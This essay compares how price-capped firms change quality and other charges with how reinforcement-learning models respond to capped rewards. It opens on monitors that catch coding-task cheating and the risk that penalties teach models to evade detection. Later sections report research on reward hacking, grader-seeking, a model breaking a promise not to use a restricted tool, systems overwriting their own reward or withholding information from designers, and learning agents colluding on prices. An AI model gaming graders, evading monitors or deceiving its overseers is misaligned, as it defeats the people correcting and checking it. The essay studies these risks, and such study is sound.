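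Penalising cheating when a monitor detects it could also shift models towards cheating that the monitor misses, which would still be rewarded. In its June post, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly overt misbehaviour. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, monitors based on language models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

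## How firms respond when a price is capped

A *price cap* is a legal upper limit on the price, or average price, that a firm may charge. Governments use caps mainly where customers have little choice of supplier, as with a water company or a telephone network. A capped firm still wants as much profit as it can get, so economists study what else it changes. It may simply sell more at the lower price, but it may also spend less on quality, add charges that the cap doesn't cover, or raise prices for other customers.

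### Ceilings, baskets and limits on profit

The simplest cap is a ceiling on one price, such as £2 for a bus ticket. For a firm that sells many products, the cap is more often on their average price. *Regulation of British Telecommunications' Profitability* (Littlechild, 1983) proposed the best-known rule of this kind for British Telecom (BT), which the British government was about to privatise. As the minister summarised it in Parliament, BT would have to keep its price increases below the rise in the Retail Price Index (RPI), a measure of inflation, for five years (Hansard, 1983). The rule became known as RPI − X, where X is a number to be specified when setting the cap (Littlechild, 2024).

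For a basket of services, the rule can be written as

$$\sum_i s_i\, g_i \le \text{RPI} - X,$$

where $g_i$ is the percentage increase in the price of service $i$ and $s_i$ is that service's share of the firm's revenue. Suppose inflation is 5% and X is 3, so the average price may rise by 2%. If line rental brings in 60% of revenue and calls bring in 40%, the company can raise rental by 10% and cut call prices by 10%, because 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A customer who makes few calls then pays more, although the company has obeyed the cap.

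Other industries needed different versions of the cap. The World Bank's *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?* describes the rule for British Gas, RPI − X + Y. X was 2% a year, and Y passed on to customers the cost of buying gas, which was nearly half of the company's total costs and outside its control. The paper also describes the rule for water companies, RPI + K, which allowed prices to rise faster than inflation because the companies had a large backlog of investment to pay for.

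*Rate-of-return regulation*, the traditional American system, limits profit instead of price. Suppose a company has £100 million of capital, an allowed return of 8% and operating costs of £50 million, so it may collect £58 million from customers. If it cuts its operating costs by £5 million, its allowed revenue falls to £53 million and its profit is still £8 million. Under a price cap that brings in £58 million, the same saving would raise its profit to £13 million, at least until the regulator next reviewed the cap. A price cap therefore gives the company a much stronger reason to cut costs, including the costs of providing good service.

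Setting the cap is difficult. Hansard records that a week after the minister's statement, an MP named Eggar asked whether the formula assumed that BT was already efficient and that equipment costs wouldn't fall much. If BT could easily cut its costs, a cap based on its existing prices would leave it with large profits. Beesley and Littlechild (1989), in *The Regulation of Privatized Monopolies in the United Kingdom*, found that RPI − X left more scope for bargaining than the American system did.

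### A monopolist that chooses price and quality

Suppose a single ferry company serves an island. If it charges a fare of $p$ pounds and offers a service of quality $q$, then

$$x = 12 + q - p$$

thousand people travel each year. One more point of quality is worth £1 to every passenger. Quality costs the company $q^2$ thousand pounds a year, however many people travel, and carrying an extra passenger costs nothing.

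Without a cap, the company's profit is highest at a fare of £8 and a quality of 4. Under a cap, the fare is fixed, so the company gains only a thousand extra fares from each additional point of quality. It therefore improves the service until the next improvement costs as much as those fares bring in, which happens at $q = p/2$. The table shows the results in thousands of passengers and thousands of pounds. The passengers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they paid.

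| Fare | Quality | Passengers | Profit | Passengers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £8 (no cap) | 4 | 8 | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| £6 | 3 | 9 | 45 | 40.5 | 85.5 |
| £4 | 2 | 10 | 36 | 50 | 86 |
| £2 | 1 | 11 | 21 | 60.5 | 81.5 |

A £6 cap raises the number of passengers even though the service gets worse, because the fare falls by £2 while the lost quality is worth only £1 to each passenger. Passengers gain from every cap in the table, but the total gain starts to fall somewhere below a fare of £5, as the company loses more profit than passengers save.

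The cap can also harm the people it is meant to help. Suppose quality is cheaper, at $0.4q^2$ thousand pounds. Without a cap, the company charges £16, offers a quality of 20 and carries 16,000 passengers. With a cap of £12, it cuts quality to 15. Each passenger saves £4 but loses service worth £5 to them, so only 15,000 travel and their total gain falls from £128,000 to £112,500.

### Spence's argument

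*Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) traces the problem to the fact that prices don't reflect how much the average customer values quality. A firm without a cap can charge more for a better product, but how much more depends on the customers who were only just willing to buy. Suppose a small improvement to the ferry is worth 30p on average to 100 passengers, but only 10p to those who almost stayed at home. The company can raise the fare by 10p without losing anyone, so it gets £10 from an improvement worth £30 to its passengers.

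Write $P(x, q)$ for the price at which the firm can sell $x$ units of quality $q$. When it raises quality slightly and keeps $x$ the same, the firm's extra revenue and its customers' total benefit are, respectively,

$$x\,\frac{\partial P(x,q)}{\partial q} \quad \text{and} \quad \int_0^x \frac{\partial P(v,q)}{\partial q}\,dv.$$

The first expression uses only the last customer's valuation, while the second adds up everybody's. The firm therefore provides too little quality for the number of people it serves if the last customer values quality less than the average customer does, and too much if the last customer values it more. In the ferry example everyone values quality equally, so the uncapped company chooses the right quality for 8,000 passengers. Its only fault is that it charges too much and carries too few people.

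A binding cap removes even the link to the last customer's valuation, because the firm can't raise its price at all. It gains from better quality only by selling more units. If $\bar p$ is the capped price and $c$ is the cost of serving another customer, the firm's benefit from a small improvement is

$$(\bar p - c)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial q}.$$

This calculation leaves out the whole of the integral above, which is the benefit to people who would have bought anyway. At the ferry's £6 cap, another point of quality would be worth £9,000 to existing passengers, and the company would receive none of it. *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation* (Beil, Kaserman and Ford, 1995) summarises Spence as showing that a monopoly with a regulated price will supply less quality than is best for society. Some people have used this result to argue that regulators should control quality as well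 as price.

The argument holds only if the cap binds, quality is costly, the firm is free to choose its quality, and the permitted price stays the same when quality improves. The result compares the firm's choice with the best quality *at the capped price*, so it doesn't prove that quality will be lower than it was before the cap. The firm may even improve quality if the lower price attracts customers who care much more about it.

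The effect of a price cap can also differ between customers. *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm (1988)* studies a monopolist whose customers differ in how much they would pay for quality. The firm has a reason to make its cheap version worse than it needs to be, so that customers who would pay more won't choose it over the expensive one. A price ceiling raises the quality offered to customers who would pay little for it and lowers the quality offered to those who would pay a lot. This may be because a firm that can't charge as much for the expensive version gains less from making the cheap one worse.

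Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation may have advantages when quality can vary. A company that earns a percentage on its capital has a reason to invest more, and some investments improve the service. But according to the 1988 paper, this works only if the better product needs more capital. If the low-quality product needs more, rate-of-return regulation reduces quality for both groups.

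### Other ways to respond

A firm can recover lost revenue by raising charges that the cap doesn't cover. A bank that has to cut its late fees could raise its interest rate, and a telephone network that has to cut its charges to other networks could raise prices for its own subscribers. Economists call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing one price down makes another rise. The firm may also shift charges from some customers to others, as BT could have done by raising line rental and cutting the price of calls.

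A firm may also change how much it sells. A cap can make a monopolist sell more, because it can no longer push the price above the cap by restricting output. But a firm would rather turn away customers who cost more to serve than the capped price. For example, a lender that can't charge risky borrowers enough to cover its losses may refuse to lend to them.

The firm may also leave the market. If running the ferry costs another £30,000 a year regardless of quality, the company still makes £6,000 with a cap of £4 but loses £9,000 with a cap of £2. It would close under the lower cap, and passengers would gain nothing instead of the £60,500 in the table.

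A firm that sells its rivals access to its network has another reason to reduce quality. The Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Quality of Service* notes that providing poor access saves the firm money and also weakens its rivals. For example, a telephone company might be slow to repair lines it rents to another company.

### Telephone service in the United States

Many American telephone companies moved from rate-of-return regulation to *incentive regulation*, which includes price caps and schemes in which a company shares its earnings with customers. *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) examined the quality of retail service between 1991 and 2002. Under incentive regulation, companies installed new telephone lines faster, and customers reported fewer faults and were more satisfied. But companies also kept fewer of their installation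 appointments and took longer to resolve reported problems.

These results don't fit a simple prediction that caps make service worse. They also don't show that companies moved effort from one kind of service to another, since incentive regulation may have affected each measure for a different reason. An earlier review, *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality* (Sappington, 2003), also found that some aspects of quality improved and others got worse.

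A regulator that looked only at installation times and fault reports would have concluded that quality had improved. The choice of measures also matters for policy, because a company can meet the standard for one measure while neglecting another. *Regulating Service Quality* (Sappington, 2005) surveys how regulators of electricity, telephone and water companies try to secure good service.

### The waterbed effect in mobile telephony

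When someone calls a mobile phone from another network, the caller's network pays the mobile network a *termination rate* for connecting the call. In Europe the caller bears this cost, but the person receiving the call chose the mobile network. Callers therefore can't avoid an expensive network, and even networks that compete hard for subscribers have a reason to charge high termination rates. Each subscriber brings in profit from incoming calls, so networks offer cheap deals to attract subscribers. If a regulator cuts termination rates, each subscriber brings in less profit and networks may offer worse deals.

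Genakos and Valletti (2009), in *Testing the "Waterbed" Effect in Mobile Telephony*, set out a model in which several similar networks compete. Each has a share $\alpha$ of the population, and a share $\alpha_0$ has no mobile phone. When the termination profit from each subscriber falls by £1, the subscriber's bill rises by

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha\,\alpha_0}$$

pounds. If 20% of people have no mobile phone, the bill rises by 20p with a single network, 82p with two and 94p with four. If everyone has one and at least two networks compete, the bill rises by the full £1. So the waterbed effect is strongest in competitive, saturated markets.

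They tested the theory with quarterly data from more than twenty countries over six years. Countries cut termination rates at different times and by different amounts, and their regulators didn't control retail prices directly. This made it possible to compare bills in countries that had introduced regulation with the general trend elsewhere. Regulation reduced termination rates by about 10% and raised retail prices by about 5% (estimates ranged from 2% to 15%), or about €25 a year for each subscriber. The networks' profits also fell, so they didn't recover everything they had lost. Vodafone, a mobile company with an interest in the result, funded the research.

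*Evaluating a Decade of Mobile Termination Rate Regulation* (Genakos and Valletti, 2015) repeated the test with data from 27 countries up to the end of 2011. It also replaced the before-and-after measure of regulation with one based on how deeply each regulator had cut rates. France, for instance, capped the rate for its two largest networks at 14.94 cents a minute in 2004 and had reduced it to 2 cents by late 2011. The table converts the paper's estimates into the change in customers' bills after a 10% cut in termination rates.

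| Countries and period | Change in bills | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2002–2006 | +8% | Yes |
| All, 2002–2011 | +1% | No |
| Regulated between 2003 and 2005, 2002–2011 | +3% | Yes |
| Regulated in 2006, 2002–2011 | −1% | No |
| Few mobile calls when regulated, 2002–2011 | +3% | Yes |
| Many mobile calls when regulated, 2002–2011 | −1% | No |

(The last four rows use countries that had regulation throughout as the comparison group. Those countries are also part of the first two rows.)

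The average waterbed effect had largely disappeared, although the margin of error still allows for an increase of about 3%. Genakos and Valletti attribute the change to the growth of calls between mobile phones. In Britain, calls from fixed lines to mobiles fell from 15.7 billion minutes in 2005 to 9.4 billion in 2012, while calls between different mobile networks rose from 16 billion to 43 billion. When a customer of one mobile network calls a customer of another, a lower termination rate reduces the costs of the caller's network and can make the networks compete harder. Both effects tend to lower bills.

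The last two rows fit this explanation, but they differ very little from the two rows above them. Countries that regulated early mostly did so when mobile calls were less common, so the effect of mobile traffic is hard to separate from other changes over the decade. The longer study also found no clear effect on profits, though its profit data were noisy.

*Asymmetry of mobile termination rates and the waterbed effect*, a study of 20 countries over 22 quarters, found that retail prices were higher where regulators let some networks charge higher termination rates than others. This is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than comparisons based on when regulation began.

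### Limits on credit card fees

The CARD Act, a 2009 US law, restricted several credit card fees. From February 2010, card companies could charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. From August 2010, they generally couldn't charge more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if one of the previous six payments had also been late. Banks warned that they would have to make up the lost revenue elsewhere.

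Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, looked for these offsetting charges in data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest card-issuing banks. They compared consumer cards with small business cards, which the law didn't cover. Fees, interest charges and lending had followed similar trends on both kinds of card before the law, so a later difference was probably due to the law.

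For customers with credit scores below 660, fees fell by 5.3% of the average balance, or about $58 a year per account. Customers with higher scores had paid fewer fees and saved about $8. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the law saved customers a total of $11.9 billion a year.

To recover the fees they lost from customers with low scores, banks would have had to raise interest charges from about 19% of the balance to more than 24%. The best estimate is that they recovered almost none of the loss this way, but the data couldn't rule out a recovery of up to 61%. Banks' total income from these accounts fell, which suggests that they didn't shift the charges to other fees or to merchants. The study also found no sign that banks lowered credit limits, and its estimate of the effect on new accounts was close to zero but imprecise.

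The result is harder to generalise because the law also restricted interest rate increases on existing accounts, which limited banks' most obvious way to recover the lost fees. Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked new accounts, where banks had more freedom, and found that interest charges hadn't risen by nearly enough to replace the fees. Their data also covered less than two years after the main rules took effect, which is too short a period to show whether banks later left the market or invested less.

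*Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market* (Nelson, 2025) studies rules that limited banks' ability to raise a borrower's interest rate after learning something new about that borrower. Under the rules, differences between borrowers' prices shrank by a third. Prices fell for high-risk borrowers and for those who respond little to price, but rose for others. More than 30% of the safest subprime borrowers faced new prices higher than they were willing to pay. Still, the average price fell, and borrowers as a group gained at every level of credit score.

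The Durbin Amendment, another US law, capped the fees that banks collect from merchants when customers pay by debit card. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, which found that banks recovered about 30% of the revenue they lost to the cap.

### What predicts displacement

The more of the bill a cap covers, the fewer other charges the firm can raise. If the cap covers every charge, the firm can still change their relative levels or reduce quality, but it can't raise the average. But coverage alone doesn't determine how much of its loss the firm will recover. Before the CARD Act, interest made up nearly half of what banks earned from customers with the lowest credit scores, so banks had a large uncapped charge they could raise. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that they did.

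They explain this by competition and by whether customers notice the fees. An invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose a company spends £5 to serve each customer. It charges an advertised price plus a late fee that every customer pays, and a new cap cuts the fee from £3 to £1. The number of customers who buy is 12 minus the advertised price if they overlook the fee, or 12 minus the advertised price and the fee together if they notice it.

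| Market | Advertised price before | Advertised price after | Share of lost fee recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, customers overlook the fee | £7 | £8 | 50% |
| Monopoly, customers notice the fee | £5.50 | £7.50 | 100% |
| Perfect competition | £2 | £4 | 100% |

When customers notice the fee, they care only about the total, so the monopolist keeps the total where it was. Under perfect competition, the total has to equal the cost of £5, so a lower fee requires a higher price. The cap saves customers money only in the first row, where each pays £9 instead of £10. Even there, the higher advertised price reduces the number of customers from five to four. (The 50% comes from the straight-line demand in the example, and other kinds of demand would give a different share.)

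A firm's response also depends on whether customers notice the uncapped charges. If customers notice interest rates but overlook fees, raising the interest rate loses customers, while adding another obscure fee may not. Bar-Gill and Bubb, in *Credit Card Pricing*, therefore distinguish two predictions about the CARD Act. If banks had used late fees to charge risky borrowers more, they should find another way to charge for that risk. If banks had used late fees because customers overlook them, they should raise other charges that customers overlook.

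Competition makes firms pass lost revenue on to their customers, but it also discourages them from cutting quality, because customers can switch to a rival. Suppose the ferry has a rival, and each point of quality now attracts three thousand more passengers instead of one thousand. With the fare capped at £6, the company would choose a quality of 9 instead of 3 if the rival didn't respond.

Where a firm has no rival, a regulator can combine the price cap with a quality standard. If the ferry company must charge at most £6 and provide a quality of at least 5, it carries 11,000 passengers and earns £41,000, only £4,000 less than with the cap alone. The passengers' gain rises from £40,500 to £60,500. Regulators also reward better service and penalize poor service, as the Regulation Body of Knowledge explains, but they first have to choose a level of quality and find a way to monitor it. To choose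 the level, they need to know the average value that all customers place on quality, which Spence thought was hard to find out. A standard also protects only the aspects of quality that are measured, so a rule about how quickly telephone companies install new lines wouldn't stop them from missing appointments.

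## Where a capped learner differs from a price-capped firm

The ferry company and the policy that writes research summaries respond to a cap in much the same way. Each can adjust several things, and each shifts effort elsewhere when a rule stops one of those things from bringing in more. The company cuts quality from 4 to 3 when its fare is capped at £6, and the policy puts its last four units of effort into confident wording when the reward for detail is capped at 6 points. The theory of employees' pay covers both cases and also helps to show where they differ.

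### Paying for some tasks and not others

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay might depend on pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so tying pay strongly to scores can draw the teacher's effort away from what the tests don't measure.

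Let $t_1$ be the teacher's effort on basic skills and $t_2$ the effort on creative thinking. A little more of each is worth $B_1$ and $B_2$ to the school, and $C(t_1, t_2)$ is the personal cost to the teacher. If the scores are exact, or the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for basic skills is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$C_{12}$ and $C_{22}$ are second derivatives of the cost, and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of $t_2$ that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of $t_1$. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and the ratio is 0.4, the school should pay 0.6. If creative thinking is worth 3 instead, the school should pay −0.2, which means penalising higher scores. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, the ratio is negative and the school should pay more than 1.

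They also show when an employer should pay no bonus. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work is on schedule but not whether it is careful, and careless work is worthless. The contractor is willing to work some hours for a fixed wage and to divide them as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds any bonus for keeping to the schedule, the contractor will stop spending hours on careful work, so a fixed wage is best.

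Suppose the contractor willingly works ten hours, and the job's value is the hours spent on the schedule times the hours spent on careful work. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider only pay that rises in a straight line, so the last two rows of the table extend their example to a capped bonus.

| Pay | Hours on schedule | Hours on careful work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, with a request to split the time evenly | 5 | 5 | 25 |
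| Bonus for every hour on schedule | 10 or more | 0 | 0 |
| Same bonus, but only for the first 6 hours | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Capped bonus, plus a smaller uncapped one for photographing the work | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The capped bonus does well when nothing else pays, because the contractor doesn't mind how the last four hours are spent and follows the homeowner's request out of goodwill. Adding a small bonus for photographs ruins this. A policy whose reward has stopped increasing has no such goodwill, but it may keep behaving as it learned to before reinforcement learning, and this may have the same effect. This is an inference from the model, not one of its results.

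Holmstrom and Milgrom compare their result about bonuses with work by Farrell and Shapiro on price contracts. That work shows that a contract that fixes a price can be worse than no contract, because it weakens the incentive to supply quality.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply this theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. An incomplete contract doesn't specify what should happen in every circumstance. They argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts, since designers can't foresee everything, careful design takes a lot of effort, and current methods can't reward some of what matters. For a self-driving car, speed is easy to reward and considerate driving is hard. The designer may therefore need to reward speed less than would otherwise be best, so that the car doesn't sacrifice consideration for other drivers to go faster.

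### Restricting a choice and changing an objective

A price cap leaves the firm's objective alone and removes some of its options. If $\Pi(p, q)$ is the profit from price $p$ and quality $q$, the firm's problem is

$$\max_{p,\,q}\ \Pi(p, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \le \bar p.$$

A reward cap leaves the options alone and changes the objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\min(r_1, c) + r_2\right].$$

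The ferry company earns £45,000 a year with the £6 cap and would earn £48,000 without it, so it would pay up to £3,000 a year to escape the cap. If the cap didn't cover boarding fees, the company could charge £2 for boarding, restore quality to 4 and make its old profit. The summary-writing policy, by contrast, would gain nothing from getting around its cap, because a seventh unit of detail adds nothing to its objective.

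But regulators can change payoffs too, as they do when they reward good service or penalise bad service. The government could even copy the reward cap exactly, by letting the ferry company charge what it likes and taking whatever part of each fare exceeds £6. With $x$ passengers, the company's profit would be

$$\min(p, 6)\,x - q^2.$$

A fare above £6 would then lose passengers and bring in nothing extra, so the company would charge £6 and offer a quality of 3, as it does under the price cap. Designers can also restrict a learner's choices instead of changing its reward, for example by preventing a coding agent from editing its tests. The distinction is therefore between rules that restrict choices and rules that change the reward, and either kind can apply to a firm or a learner.

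The firm and the learner differ even when their rules have the same form. The ferry's owners want money whatever the tax rules are, and would pay up to £3,000 a year to have this tax repealed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly note that employees bring their own preferences to a job, whereas an AI system's goal is supposed to come from its designer. They add that a conflict can still arise when the stated reward differs from what the designer wants.

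### What happens when the cap goes

If the government abolished the fare cap, the ferry company could charge £8 the next morning, but deleting a reward cap from the training code would not change a trained policy until someone trained it again. This is because, as the essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* explains, a system whose training has ended still chooses actions but no longer learns from feedback, whereas people do both at once.

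Retraining may not undo the effect of the cap either. If only one answer in 10,000 now contains the extra detail, about one in 1,250 groups of eight answers will include it, and the other groups can't reinforce it. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, answers remained extremely short well after the brevity reward's weight had fallen to zero.

Firms can also be slow to change, though. If the ferry company sold its better boat when the cap came in, it can raise its fare overnight once the cap is lifted but may need years to restore the service. A designer can sometimes change a language model's behaviour immediately by changing its instructions. The contrast is sharpest between a firm's prices, which it can change at will, and a policy's trained tendencies.

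### Does a trained system value reward?

Economists assume that a firm wants profit. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it is usually a mistake to assume that a trained system wants reward in the same way. Training uses reward as a signal to strengthen some ways of thinking and behaving, and the system needn't want the signal itself. Turner calls a system a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

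Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish, picking it up and throwing it away. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press the button, because training has not strengthened decisions about it.

Turner argues that selecting systems for getting a lot of reward need not produce systems that seek reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people care about many other things. Training that selects for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, a robot that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks reward.

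This reply is weaker when a model can earn reward without doing the task. If a program can pass its tests without solving the problem, a model that asks what the grader will accept can earn more than one that tries to solve the problem, so training should favour the first kind of thinking. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the general principle that a pattern of thought becomes more common to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to select it.

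Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that seeking reward is a simple goal that works across many tasks, which may make it easier to learn than a separate motive for each one. But it also says that such motives are far from certain to arise, and that similar motives are about as plausible. For example, a system might give up reward because it wants developers to deploy it. A reward cap wouldn't limit what such a system wanted.

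Turner's essay concerns methods such as PPO, and he also notes that he hadn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Pretraining data usually includes text about rewards and graders, so such a model may already produce some thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen from the start.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models act on what they believe a grader wants. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write certain loops in the programming language Python, and another authority, such as the user or the developer, that prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The *grader gap* is how much more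 often the first copy uses list comprehensions than the second. If the first copy used them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in favour of the grader's preference.

The test covered several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, but it stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early one's did. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise not to use a restricted tool.

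A test of the method used a model that another group had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second such model changed far less, which matched that group's view that it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

These results are evidence against the idea that trained models ignore reward, but they don't refute Turner's claim. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also point out that reward hacking can be a narrow habit. A model might always skip difficult tests without thinking about a grader.

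The comparison also simplifies firms, because a firm can contain many people who don't gain directly from its profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that managers of chain-owned fast-food restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for profit or sales, while franchisees pay the chain at most 10% of sales.

The dispute matters less than it might seem for predicting what a cap does during training, because the update strengthens high-scoring outputs whatever the model's goals are. It matters more after deployment, when the reward is gone. If the policy learned confident wording as a habit, it will probably keep it. If it learned to do whatever a grader rewards, its behaviour will depend on whether it infers that its output is being graded.

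### Who punishes poor quality

Even under a fare cap, the ferry company provides some quality because better service attracts passengers. Competition and legal liability can also protect quality without help from the regulator.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe similar protections for employment contracts. They imagine paying someone for each box carried across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but if a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it. A worker who broke it might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase unless the designer adds a penalty for breaking it.

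Governments cap prices mainly where customers have few alternatives, so price-capped firms often face weak market discipline. AI companies also face pressure from customers, rivals and courts to fix bad behaviour, but this pressure affects the learned policy only when somebody responds with new training data, a new reward or a decision to withdraw the model.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest bringing more of this information into the reward. A system that labels photographs on a social network could also earn reward for the size of the network or its advertising revenue, and lose reward for bad publicity. An offensive label would then reduce its reward even if the designer hadn't thought of it. But such measures respond slowly and depend on many other things, so a single label would have little visible effect on them.

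A modern language model may also walk around the vase even without a penalty for breaking it, because training on text has taught it a lot about what people ordinarily expect. But later reinforcement learning can weaken this tendency if breaking vases lets the model move the boxes faster.

### Information and search

A regulator has to set a price cap without knowing everything the firm knows. A cap helped passengers in one version of the ferry example and harmed them in the other. The ferry company knows which version is closer to the truth and has a reason to mislead the regulator or to lobby for a looser cap.

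A designer has much better access to the learner than a regulator has to a firm. He can record every reward component, read the sampled answers, return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the run with a different cap, whereas a regulator can't repeat a year with a different fare. If the designer has a trustworthy measure of the true objective, he can find out by experiment which cap works best.

The learner's own advantage is the number of things it tries. A run that samples eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts produces 800,000 answers. If each answer has a one-in-100,000 chance of finding some loophole, the probability that the run finds it at least once is over 99.9%. One success may lead to only a small update, but that update makes the next success more likely. A ferry company might try a few new fares a year, although its managers can also look for a loophole deliberately.

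A designer may be able to inspect every number in a network and still not know why it gave an answer. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them, and that its written reasoning often doesn't match its final action well.

### How much small gains matter

Profit has a fixed scale, so the ferry company wouldn't introduce a charge for replacing lost tickets if it would bring in £10 a year and cost £50 to administer. Under GRPO, once a cap makes the other rewards tie, a tiny bonus can determine the whole update, so the learner may respond strongly to something a firm would ignore.

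Algorithms that subtract only the mean don't magnify small bonuses in this way, and firms don't always ignore small differences. If two suppliers offer identical goods and every customer buys from the cheaper one, a supplier can win all the sales by charging a penny less. The learner and the firm therefore differ most when the firm is a monopolist and the learner is a policy trained with group standardisation.

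### Models that reason about their graders

Some of these differences should narrow if models increasingly act on beliefs about how their graders work. None of the works discussed here tests how such a model responds to a cap, so what follows is inference from their results.

The delay after a cap is lifted could become much shorter. In the honesty experiment, reading different documents about the grader was enough to make the two copies behave differently. A model that read and believed an announcement about a new reward might adjust before being trained on that reward, much as a ferry company reacts to a change in the law.

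A system could also try to escape its cap. Redwood Research expects a system that seeks the reward used in training to overwrite that reward if it finds a bug that lets it. By the same reasoning, such a system would raise its own cap if it could. Its aims would then extend beyond the capped objective, much as a firm wants more profit than it can make at the permitted price.

The designer would also lose some of its advantage in information. Redwood Research proposes *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training inside an isolated system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. But the model might not believe the offer, and training it against the test could just teach it to distrust such offers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a more strategic system that expects its designers to rewrite its reward and withholds information to prevent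 this. They compare the problem to renegotiating a contract, where an employer may have to pay a worker to accept new terms.

The difference in outside checks would narrow less. A model that expected its work to be inspected might avoid poor work, but it would be responding to the expected inspection and not to the customer's actual loss. Group standardisation wouldn't change, because the training algorithm applies it whatever the model believes.

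### Learning agents under a price cap

In some simulations, the firm is a learning system. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) modelled the British electricity market of 2018, with 60 companies and 1,085 power plants. Companies offered electricity for the following day, and those whose offers were accepted all received the highest accepted price. Most companies bid the cost of producing one more unit, but one company, or a group acting together, used reinforcement learning to choose bids that would increase its profit.

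When the learning bidders controlled more than about 11% of capacity, prices began to rise by about 25%. Above about 35%, prices rose much more steeply. A price cap of roughly twice the average market price greatly reduced the effect and kept the market competitive.

Here the law limits the price while the learner's reward is still profit, so the learner has the same objective and restriction as a firm but adapts through training. The cap also limits its reward, since it can earn at most the capped price minus the production cost on each unit of electricity.

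That may help explain why a cap well above the average price can still affect ordinary bids. Suppose a unit costs £40 to produce. A bid of £50 is always accepted and earns £10, while a very high bid succeeds only one time in ten. Without a cap, a bid of £600 earns £56 on average. With a cap of £100, the highest allowed bid earns only £6 on average, so the moderate bid is better. (This invented example assumes that the company receives its own bid, which leaves out the effect of other bidders on the price.)

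The simulation was also a favourable setting for a cap. The learning agents chose prices, and a unit of electricity is much the same whoever produces it, so they had no quality to cut. A real company might also neglect maintenance or keep a plant out of the market. The result shows that a cap can restrain learned bidding, but it gives little evidence about whether agents would exploit something the cap doesn't cover.

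Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four generators that learned separately. Each saw market prices and its own output and profit, but not the others' bids. In some cases, they learned to keep profits above competitive levels in ways that suggested collusion, although nobody had told them to collude. High profits alone don't prove collusion, so one of the tests made a generator bid purely for short-term profit and checked whether the others punished it by temporarily lowering their own bids. Kell and colleagues chose in advance which companies would act together, so their result is weaker evidence about whether a price cap would restrain agents that learn to coordinate on their own.
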